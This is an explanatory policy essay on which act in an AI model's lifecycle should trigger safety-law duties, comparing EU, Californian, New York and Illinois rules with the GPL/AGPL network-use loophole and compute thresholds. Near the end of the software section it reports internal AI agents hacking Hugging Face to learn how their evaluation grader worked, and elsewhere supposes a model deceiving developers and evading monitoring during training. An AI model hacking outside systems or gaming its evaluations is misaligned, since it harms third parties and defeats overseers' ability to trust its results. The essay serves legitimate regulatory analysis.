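# Which act in the AI lifecycle should trigger safety obligations

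## The steps from training to use, and how a law attaches a duty to one of them

Laws on the safety of advanced AI give companies duties, such as assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, publishing how they manage that risk, or reporting serious accidents to a public office. Each law has to name the act that brings a company under it, which is called the trigger. The trigger could be training a model, using it inside the company, selling access to it, publishing it for anyone to download, running a copy of another company's model, or building a product on it. The choice of trigger determines who owes the duty and from what date. It can also leave a loophole, since a company may be able to create the risk that worried the legislature without performing the named act.

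The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws of this kind, and different acts trigger different duties in them. AI governance documents more widely tend to focus on the later stages of a model's life. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to sort such documents by the six lifecycle stages defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. The documents mention risks most often at the "deployment" and "operation and monitoring" stages. But a document can mention a risk without imposing a duty, and "deployment" is too broad a term here because it covers both selling access to a model that stays on the company's own servers and giving the model itself away.

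### What happens to a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer starts with more or less random weights, runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. Developers call this long first run pre-training. They then run shorter rounds of fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Legislators measure the amount of training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, written FLOP.

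During training, the weights are stored on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can halt the run, change the data, return to an earlier saved copy or delete everything. A cloud company that rents out the machines could switch them off, but nobody else can control the model, and people outside may not know it exists.

Internal use comes next. Staff use the model for coding, experiments and tests, sometimes for months before any customer sees it. The weights stay with the developer, which nominally has complete control. The risks at this step are mostly failures of that control, in which someone steals the weights or the model gets around the limits on what it may do. *California SB 53* (2025), quoted here from an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the largest developers to plan for securing "unreleased model weights" and for a model "circumventing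 oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

A developer that wants customers usually begins with an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the network, and the model runs on the developer's servers and returns only the answer. Chat websites work much like this. Because the weights stay on its servers, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, and quickly change or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through the API, and the altered weights stay on the developer's servers as well. The main change from internal use is that people the developer has never met can now use the model.

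Publishing the weights is the hardest step in the sequence to undo. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own hardware with no connection to the developer, and train it further, possibly removing the refusals the developer trained in. The developer can take the file down and sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who want to use published weights pay a host to run them. The host holds a copy of the weights and, much like an API operator, can monitor its service, filter it or shut it down. The original developer cannot shut the model off, and if one host closes, its customers can move to another.

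Other firms alter the model or build on it. A downstream modifier trains published weights further and then holds a new set, usually using a small fraction of the original compute. A product builder may leave the weights unchanged and add software that gives the model standing instructions, access to a database, and tools such as a web browser. If the product calls an API, its builder holds no weights, and the API's operator can stop the product by cutting the connection. If the product runs on downloaded weights, the builder or the host it pays must be the one to stop it.

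### Three firms

Suppose Firm A trains a general model with 2×10^26 operations. For six months only its own staff use it. Firm A then sells access through an API and later publishes the weights. Firm B, a hosting company, downloads the weights and sells its own customers access to the model. Firm C also downloads the weights, trains the model further with 2×10^25 operations, and sells a product built on the result. Firm A earns more than $500 million a year, and all three firms have customers in the European Union and the United States.

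| Act | Who holds the weights | Who can still stop or change the model |
|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | A | A |
| A uses it internally for six months | A | A |
| A sells API access | A | A, for every customer at once |
| A publishes the weights | A and everyone who downloads them | Each holder, for its own copy |
| B hosts the model | B, among others | B, for its own service |
| C trains it further and sells a product | C holds the altered version | C, for its own version |

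Firm C's run is 2×10^25 operations, a tenth the size of Firm A's, and was chosen to fall between two legal thresholds. Taken alone, it is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Added to Firm A's original run, it makes 2.2×10^26, which is above both. So whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whose computing a law counts, and the laws count it differently.

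### The laws and their dates

One part of the EU AI Act, enacted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, demand access to a model to test it, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Firm A could do this by shutting off access to its API, but a recall can do very little about weights that people have already downloaded.

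The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amending package postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package did not postpone the duties for models.

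California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, so it is the only one of the three state laws already in effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives January 2027 instead. That looks like a mistake, since January 2027 is when the statute requires state agencies' first annual reports.

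New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two signing dates, and sources differ on which they cite. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it later, as is usual in New York. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk therefore dates the "final version" to March. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition and left duties to publish and report.

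Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and most other accounts. Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 either way. Duties to file a disclosure with the state and to protect whistleblowers begin on that date, and duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

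Congress has not passed an equivalent law, though bills are pending. The federal government may challenge the state laws, since an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to contest in court state AI laws that the administration considers excessive. When KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compared the three statutes in August, it was still unclear whether the task force would target any of them.

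### Four parts of a rule

A legal duty can be divided into four parts: the act that triggers it, the actor it binds, the size threshold, and its reach, meaning the stages of a model's life that the duty covers once triggered. SB 53, for example, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The trigger is deploying, which in this statute means making the model available to a third party. The actor is a frontier developer, meaning someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The threshold is 10^26 operations.

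A firm can perform the act that triggers a duty without being one of the actors the law binds. Firm B performs the triggering act every day by making a frontier model available to third parties, but it owes no report because it has trained nothing and so is not a frontier developer. To cover Firm B, a legislature would have to change which actors the law binds, but it could keep the same trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have bound operators of computing clusters and third-party auditors as well as developers, as CSIS notes, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

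Thresholds keep small companies out, and the number chosen greatly affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. The counts rest on estimates and are probably too low by now, but the gap between the two thresholds is real. The state laws add a second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million, and reserve their heavier duties for developers who exceed both. A threshold is also more useful if a company can tell in advance whether it will exceed it. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can know before they start training that the law will cover them,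 and whether outsiders can check.

Reach is the easiest of the four to confuse with the trigger. For a smaller frontier developer, the Californian report needs only product information: release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer such as Firm A must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Some of that work may date from the months when only Firm A's staff had the model, because the framework a large developer must follow has to cover how it reviews such assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The duty therefore reaches much further back for Firm A, even though the trigger is the same for both companies.

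European law reaches further still, both before and after the step that triggers its duties. Most of the model duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which for Firm A is the day it opens the API to European customers. But the technical documentation must describe the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. Firm A cannot reconstruct all that from memory, so if it expects to sell in Europe, it has to keep records from the first day of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at "the large pre-training run", and PPC Land, a trade publication, quotes the requirement that providers keep the documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle.

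One statute can contain several triggers, so describing a law as simply "triggered by release" can be misleading. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model meant for the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Firm A's run passes that mark when it is one-twentieth complete, and Firm A presumably knew from its own plans that it would, so the notice is due during training or even earlier, many months before the API opens. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so any of three acts triggers the same duty.

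A duty that covers earlier steps still has no effect if the act that triggers it never happens. Suppose Firm A decides, after its six months of internal use, that the model is worth more as a private tool and never releases it. The Californian transparency report never falls due, and the risk assessments it would have summarised stay out of public view. The state's Office of Emergency Services would still receive confidential summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months, because SB 53 ties that duty to internal use.

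## The software precedent: distributing a program versus running it for others

Firm A can avoid California's transparency report by never releasing its model. Web companies were in a similar position in the early 2000s. A widely used software licence required them to share their improvements to a program when they distributed copies of it. They instead ran the program on their own servers and let customers use it through a browser, so the requirement didn't apply. Between 2002 and 2007 the licence's drafters and users argued over whether running a program for others should carry the same duty as distributing it. A safety law faces much the same choice over whether to treat selling access to a model like publishing its weights.

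### When the GPL requires sharing

Copyright law normally forbids people to copy or alter somebody else's program unless they have a licence, which usually sets conditions. Under a copyleft licence, anyone may alter the program and pass it on, but whoever passes it on must also supply the source code, the text that programmers edit, and give recipients the same rights. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Free Software Foundation first released in 1989.

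These conditions apply only once someone else gets a copy. Webster (2002), in *The Affero GPL*, quoted the foundation's guidance that an organization can alter a program and use it internally without releasing it. According to ifrOSS's *What are the obligations involved in the internal use of software*, most lawyers think that under version 2 of the GPL, use is internal as long as the program stays within one legal person, such as a limited company.

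The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3*, released in June 2007, avoids basing its conditions on the word "distribute". National copyright laws define that word differently, as the foundation's *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) explained, and they differ on whether giving a copy to a related company counts. The license instead defines two terms of its own. To "propagate" a program is to do anything with it that needs copyright permission, except running it or modifying a private copy. To "convey" it is "any kind of propagation that enables other parties to make or receive copies". This excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" if no copy is transferred. The duty to share source code applies when someone conveys the program.

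Suppose a company downloads a GPL program for running online shops, and its programmers make the search function twice as fast. The GPL allows them to modify a private copy like this. It also allows the company to install the new version on a thousand rented servers, because a company may hand the program to a contractor that runs it exclusively on the company's behalf. Millions of customers then use the website, but they receive only web pages while the program stays on the servers, so the company doesn't have to share its source code with anyone. If the site sends part of the program to run in the customer's browser, that part is a copy, and the duty to share source code does apply to it.

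Programmers called this the ASP loophole, after "application service provider", then the term for a company that ran software for others over the internet. The loophole undermined the sharing arrangement. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a developer who releases a program under the GPL and later finds someone else running a better version on a server. The original developer can use the service but never sees the changes, so cannot build on them.

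### Five years of attempts to close it

The first fix came from Affero, Inc., a small company that ran an online service through which members of web communities could rate one another's contributions and donate money. Its software let any user download the complete source code from any screen, and Affero wanted to stop others from removing that feature. In March 2002 the Free Software Foundation (2002) announced its support for the Affero General Public License, which was version 2 of the GPL with one added provision protecting the download feature. Two days later, Cavalier (2002) complained in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?* that the provision was ineffective because it required operators to let users request the source code but did not clearly require them to send it.

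The foundation said in 2002 that it was considering the same provision for the next version of the GPL. By January 2006, when it published the first draft, it had decided against a network duty for everyone, on the ground that different parties held strong and incompatible positions. It proposed instead to let individual programmers add such a duty to their own code. FSFE's *The changes between GPLv2 and draft 2 of GPLv3* reproduces the second draft, which put this option in clause 7b4. The clause let a programmer require that people using a modified version over a network be able to get its source code "through the same network session".

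In March 2007 the Free Software Foundation dropped the clause. It had expected commercial users to oppose a compulsory network duty, but it admitted in its explanation of the third draft that it was surprised they also opposed an optional one. Some of them wrongly believed that a network condition on one part of a program would spread to the rest. Many feared that slightly different network clauses would proliferate, each with commercial consequences they could not predict. Other developers wanted the duty in the GPL itself and objected to the wording of the option. The foundation concluded that no redraft would satisfy both groups, and it considered a compulsory clause "too drastic".

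The clause also had drafting problems. Smith (2007), writing for the foundation in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, pointed out that it obliged people to keep particular ways of delivering source code. This would be a problem for someone who adapted the program to communicate through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, which is poorly suited to sending files. Smith also thought that a separate licence would be easier on companies that wanted nothing to do with the duty, because they could refuse that licence by name instead of checking every GPL program for extra conditions. Privacy was also a concern. FSFE's *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS* reports that most of the developers who commented strongly opposed a network clause in the GPL, and links the controversy to people's freedom to keep modified versions private.

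So the foundation kept the GPL's old trigger and, in November 2007, released the GNU Affero General Public License version 3 (AGPLv3) for programmers who wanted the network duty. Each licence lets programmers combine its code with code under the other.

### What section 13 requires

Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) sets out the new duty in a single paragraph. Anyone who modifies the program must have the modified version prominently offer its source code, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely over a network.

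AGPLv3 keeps the GPL's statement that network interaction is not conveying, and adds a second duty with its own trigger. People often describe this as a wider definition of distribution. DeVault (2020), for instance, wrote in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda* that the licence updates what counts as distributing the software. That is a fair summary of the effect, but not of the drafting. The difference matters because the second trigger has a condition that merely operating a server does not meet.

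*Reading AGPL*, a line-by-line guide to the licence, says the network duty applies only if you have modified the program and your version supports remote interaction. It finds it odd that the preamble describes a duty on "the operator of a network server" while the operative paragraph binds whoever modified the program. The guide strongly suspects that the foundation was constrained by its own positions that its licences rested on copyright alone and that running a program for any purpose was a basic freedom. Section 9 accordingly lets people run a copy without accepting the licence. The foundation could not easily attach a duty to running a server, so it attached one to modification, which copyright clearly covers.

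The foundation was less cautious about the condition of remote interaction. Several commenters worried that the phrase would cover requests to mail servers and web servers as well as websites. The Free Software Foundation's *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007) confirmed that it would. The drafters kept the broad phrase because nobody could predict how people would use software over networks in future, and a narrower one would risk "loopholes or obsolescence". They also made sure the source code included any libraries the program needed, because an operator could otherwise hide its changes in a library.

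### What still escapes

An operator that runs an unmodified copy owes its users nothing under section 13. Kaufman, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, reads the text this way in *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3* and thinks that many standard installations never trigger the duty. In *www/licenses why-affero-gpl.html*, Stallman (2015) logged a May 2015 correction to the foundation's own web page, stating that the requirement applies only to modified versions.

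How serious this gap is depends on the purpose of the rule. Macdonald, in *Open Source Licensing in the Networked Era*, calls the Affero licence futile, partly because most businesses have little interest in modifying software. If that is right, section 13 does not apply to most commercial use, but those businesses also have few improvements to withhold, and the original source code is usually available from the project where it was developed. Users of an unmodified service are worse off mainly when they cannot tell from the site which program it runs.

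The case is more awkward when one company modifies the program and another runs it. *Does the AGPL Work?* (2023) imagines that Company A alters an AGPL program and sends it to Company B with the source code offer intact. Company B hosts it behind a proxy, a second server that relays traffic between the program and its users, and sets the proxy to delete the link to the source code. On a literal reading, both companies have complied, since Company A kept the offer and Company B did not modify the program, but the users get no offer.

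A court might well refuse to read section 13 so literally, especially if A and B had planned the arrangement together. One commenter on Kaufman's article thought the result was so absurd that this reading must be wrong. *Reading AGPL* is less hopeful, because a judge who finds the operative paragraph clear may never turn to the preamble. There is almost no case law on the question.

A company can also modify an AGPL program and run it for itself without publishing anything. Even if its employees count as remote users when they connect to a company server, section 13 entitles only those employees to the source code.

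### How companies responded

Some well-known projects use the AGPL, including the social network software Mastodon, but only a minority of projects do. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences, counts visits to its licence pages. Its *Top Open Source licenses in 2024* gives AGPLv3 13,300 page views, and its *Top Open Source licenses in 2025* gives it 20,000, against 55,000 for GPLv3 and 1.53 million for the MIT licence, which has no copyleft. Page views reflect interest in a licence rather than its adoption. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that licences without copyleft fell from 82% of its GitHub sample in 2022 to 73% in 2025. It warned that this could be a sampling error, since data on software packages showed no similar shift, but noted that a few major projects had returned to AGPLv3.

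Large web companies mostly responded by refusing to use AGPL code. Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids employees to use it in any product, or to install AGPL programs on a work laptop without special permission. Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube are all network services, and Google reasons that one careless import might oblige it to publish the source code of a core product. Google calls the ban "aggressively-broad", and it is much wider than section 13 requires. Asay (2008), in *Google’s Festering Problem with the AGPL*, complained about Google's earlier refusal to host other people's AGPL projects on its code-sharing site. Vadim Tkachenko, a founder of the database company Percona, told The Stack that many organizations have explicit policies against AGPL software.

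Some software companies found the AGPL too weak, because cloud providers could sell access to an unmodified database and owe its makers nothing. In 2018 MongoDB, a database company that had used the AGPL, wrote a stricter licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). It requires anyone who offers the program as a service, modified or not, to publish the source code of both the program and the surrounding service. Redis, another database company, adopted the SSPL in March 2024. Trollope (2025) writes in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the change achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintain their own version of the software. It also damaged relations with Redis's developer community, and the company added AGPLv3 as an option a year later. The stricter trigger therefore stopped the cloud providers from using new versions of Redis, but it did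 not get them to publish the code of their services.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The acts in the software dispute correspond fairly closely to steps in the life of a model.

| Act in software | Source code due under GPLv3? | Source code due under AGPLv3? | Nearest step for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing out copies | Yes | Yes | Publishing the weights |
| Running your own modified version for the public | No | Yes | API provision |
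| Running an unmodified copy for the public | No | No | Hosting another company's model |
| Running a modified version privately | No | No | Internal use |

A safety law that copied the GPL's trigger would apply to Firm A only when it published the weights, even if many customers had already used the model through the API. California's SB 53 avoids this version of the ASP loophole because it counts providing a model through an API as deploying it.

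SB 53 does have a gap like the one in section 13 of the AGPL, though, because each binds only those who performed an earlier act. Firm B escapes SB 53 because it has not trained a model, much as an operator of AGPL code escapes section 13 if it has not modified the code. MongoDB responded by binding whoever offers the service. A legislature could do the same for hosts, but it would have to decide which safety duties a company can carry out on a model it did not train.

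Legislatures have more freedom here than the Free Software Foundation had. A licence can impose conditions only on people who need its permission, so section 13 of the AGPL reaches server operators indirectly, through a condition on modification. A statute can name training, running or possessing a model as the trigger without relying on copyright. A statute is also harder to avoid. Google can decline AGPL code and write its own, whereas a company that dislikes a safety law must stay below its thresholds or outside its territory. But a legislature has to choose for everyone, while the foundation could settle an argument by publishing two licences and letting programmers choose.

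The duties differ even more than the triggers do. Section 13 of the AGPL requires an operator to share code it already has, and sharing it late does little harm. Under section 8, a first-time violator who corrects the breach within 30 days of receiving notice permanently regains its rights. But if a company assesses a model's dangers 30 days after an accident, the assessment comes too late to prevent it. This is a reason for safety duties to apply before the first outside use, and perhaps earlier, whereas a duty to share code can wait until there are users to share it with.

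The AGPL's remedy would not suit a dangerous model either. Users would need the model's weights to run and alter it, so an equivalent duty would force Firm A to publish them, which is the hardest step to undo. Even for ordinary software, the GNU Project concedes that having the source code gives users no control over what someone else's server does with their data.

The comparison is weakest for private use. The foundation's 2006 rationale calls privately modifying and running a program "basic freedoms", and the GPL deliberately protects them. The rationale also rejects banning software from safety-critical uses, arguing that users should be free to run a program for any purpose. This position is easier to defend when the main drawback of private use is that other programmers never see the improvements. An AI model used internally can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. According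 to Victoria Krakovna, this happened in July 2026, when internal OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the grader in their evaluation worked.

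## Training as the trigger

Training is the earliest act that a safety law is likely to use as a trigger. Until it begins, there are no weights for anyone to steal, misuse or use internally, so a duty that starts with training can be in force before any of those things happen. A large training run is also hard to hide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that such runs usually last two to four months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers often rent those chips from cloud companies, which keep billing records.

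Training compute is a convenient way to decide which models are large enough to trigger obligations. A company can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check the estimate against hardware records without learning how the model works. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a threshold based on the number of operations exempts most groups that could not afford to comply.

### Estimating training compute

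A model's parameters are, for this purpose, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total for a run is therefore roughly:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5×10^13 training tokens (15 trillion):

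6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25

This model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the US threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of about the same size. The formula gave 3.8×10^25, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

Firm A's model has 10^12 parameters and 3.3×10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (3.3×10^13) ≈ 2×10^26

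That is above both thresholds. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those parameters.

A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If Firm A used 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed, the run would take 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. The European Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which could determine whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

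### Duties before the run starts

California's SB 1047 of 2024 attached the heaviest duties to training. A developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down fully before initial training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

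Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to publishing weights, since a developer cannot switch off other people's copies. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked more broadly whether the law should go by cost and computation at all, or should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later, the legislature returned to the subject with SB 53, which left out the duties before training.

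New York has kept a small obligation triggered by training. The RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, forbids a large frontier developer to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and New York's penalty is $1,000 a day. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. None of this concerns the model. The statement is useful because it gives the state people to contact, but it doesn't make the training safer.

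### Reports that training sets off

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used training to trigger a report. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to provide information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. This threshold was to apply until the department set its own technical conditions. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked a public database on 30 December 2024, they found no known model above it. President Trump revoked the order three weeks later, so few finished models, if any, can have exceeded the threshold while the order was in force.

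The EU's two-week notice is now the main working example of a training trigger. The period can start when a provider learns that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which the Commission interprets strictly in its guidelines. Companies allocate computing before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before starting and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. Firm A's duty to notify therefore arises when it settles its plans, probably before the run has begun. The notice must give the expected compute to two significant figures, here 2.0×10^26, and explain the estimate. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises.

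How early a company "knows" is debatable. Erben and colleagues set out six possible moments, ranging from infrastructure planning, which can take place up to a year before training, to the day the run ends. They favour the point when the company commits resources to the final configuration, usually a few days to two weeks before training starts. Earlier estimates are too uncertain, and later ones arrive after most of the money is committed. They concede that a notice at this stage may contain little information about risk, because training has not started, and they suggest further submissions after training and when the model is final.

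The timing also makes it hard for a provider to contest the classification. The provider may argue in its notice that the model will not match the most advanced ones, but it can support this only with forecasts, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason against classification. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine.

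This notice is in some tension with the rest of the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while the Commission treats the notice as a duty that arises during development. The two are consistent if the duty applies only to companies that intend to sell in the EU. But then training triggers the duty only if the company also plans to sell there, and that plan can change.

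### Training as a way to define who is covered

SB 53 uses training mainly to decide who is covered, and attaches most of its duties to later acts. According to the copy of its definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Firm A becomes a frontier developer on the first day of its run because it intends to use 2×10^26. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, but its safety staff have whistleblower protection from the start.

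The definition of a frontier model applies later. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Firm A's model does not pass that mark until halfway through the run. If the model deceived its developers and evaded their monitoring after only 8×10^25 operations, SB 53, read literally, would not require Firm A to report a critical safety incident, because such an incident must involve a frontier model. The legislature probably did not intend this, and could fix it by extending the definition to models still in training.

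Gluck reports that the RAISE Act copies these definitions but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The act also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, while SB 53 does not.

### Counting what happens after pre-training

Developers now put a model through many rounds of training after the first long run, so a training threshold means little without a rule for counting those later rounds.

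| Rule | Threshold | Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Not specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already covered |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counted, as part of "cumulative" compute |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | Counted, along with other material modifications |

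Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. But a company could apparently have trained a model with 9×10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9×10^25, and stayed outside the bill with a total of 1.8×10^26. SB 53 closes this gap by counting the original run and all later training together.

Computing for reinforcement learning is harder to count than computing for fine-tuning, because much of it goes into the model's attempts at tasks rather than into adjusting the weights. SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning without specifying whether failed attempts count. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, which should cover the attempts. It excludes the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.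 It also excludes safety testing, so a company does not push itself over the threshold by testing more.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest ignoring fine-tuning unless it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, because they calculate that it takes about 14.4% more training to produce a measurable general improvement. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%. The EU has a separate rule on whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original compute as its own.

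### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can approach the teacher's ability with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a reduction of up to about tenfold. That figure is optimistic, since the best distilled models in one experiment they plot needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Either reduction could bring a model below a compute threshold. They also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only the student.

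Suppose Firm A keeps its large model in-house and uses it to generate 10^12 tokens of private training text. The firm then trains a student model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5×10^13 tokens, including that text. The student's own training run takes 9×10^24 operations.

Under SB 53, the student is far from being a frontier model, so Firm A can sell it without publishing a transparency report. Firm A is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and it keeps the duties that follow from that status. This is an advantage of defining a developer by what it has trained, but the definition doesn't cover an unrelated company that buys access to Firm A's model and trains a student on the model's answers.

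The EU result depends on which compute the Commission's guidelines count. They exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate private synthetic text, even text the developer discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's 10^12 tokens take about 2×10^24 operations. That brings the student's total to 1.1×10^25, just above the threshold. With a quarter as much text, the total would be 9.5×10^24, just below it. If Firm A put the text on a public website, it might not have to count that compute, because the guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data.

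Another passage in the guidelines may make this arithmetic irrelevant for Firm A. It treats everything a provider develops from its own large pre-training run as the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A law firm's commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), concludes that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger original did. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, Firm A's student has the same status as its teacher. The guidelines do not explain how to reconcile this with excluding the teacher's compute, and the passage would not cover a student developed by another company.

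Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. A law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for student models. They thought the burden would be light, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations. But they also note that a team of six built Orca, a well-known student of OpenAI's models. The first fix would impose on such teams duties written for the largest companies in the industry.

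### Splitting the run, moving it or buying the result

Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 8×10^25 more. SB 53 adds the two runs together, so the result is a frontier model. It is less clear that either company is a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much compute a person has used or intends to use, and each company has used less than 10^26 operations. A court could still attribute the first run to the second company, because the definition refers to the same counting rule. SB 53's revenue test expressly includes the revenue of affiliated companies, but its compute test doesn't mention affiliates, so a group that divided a run between two subsidiaries could also argue that neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, a provider that merges sets of weights, or starts from existing ones, generally has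 to count the compute used to produce them.

Developers could avoid a law that applied only to training within its territory by training abroad. The laws in force prevent this by relying on other connections to the territory. New York's law covers a model trained in Texas if someone operates it in New York, and the EU's covers providers from anywhere once they supply the Union market. These laws still don't cover a company that trains abroad and does no business in the territory, even if someone later steals its weights and uses them there.

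Secret training runs are also a problem domestically. Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and require cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Erben and colleagues discuss all four measures, but warn that it is unclear whether the Commission has the legal power to obtain cloud companies' data, and that most of the measures need international cooperation.

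A company that buys a finished model escapes SB 53 for the same reason as Firm B. The sale counts as deployment, so the seller must publish a transparency report. But if the buyer loses control of the model, it has no duty to report the accident, and the seller may not know about it. The EU's broader definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets the model under its own name, but most of that company's duties begin when it markets the model, regardless of when it bought it.

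### Computing at the time of use

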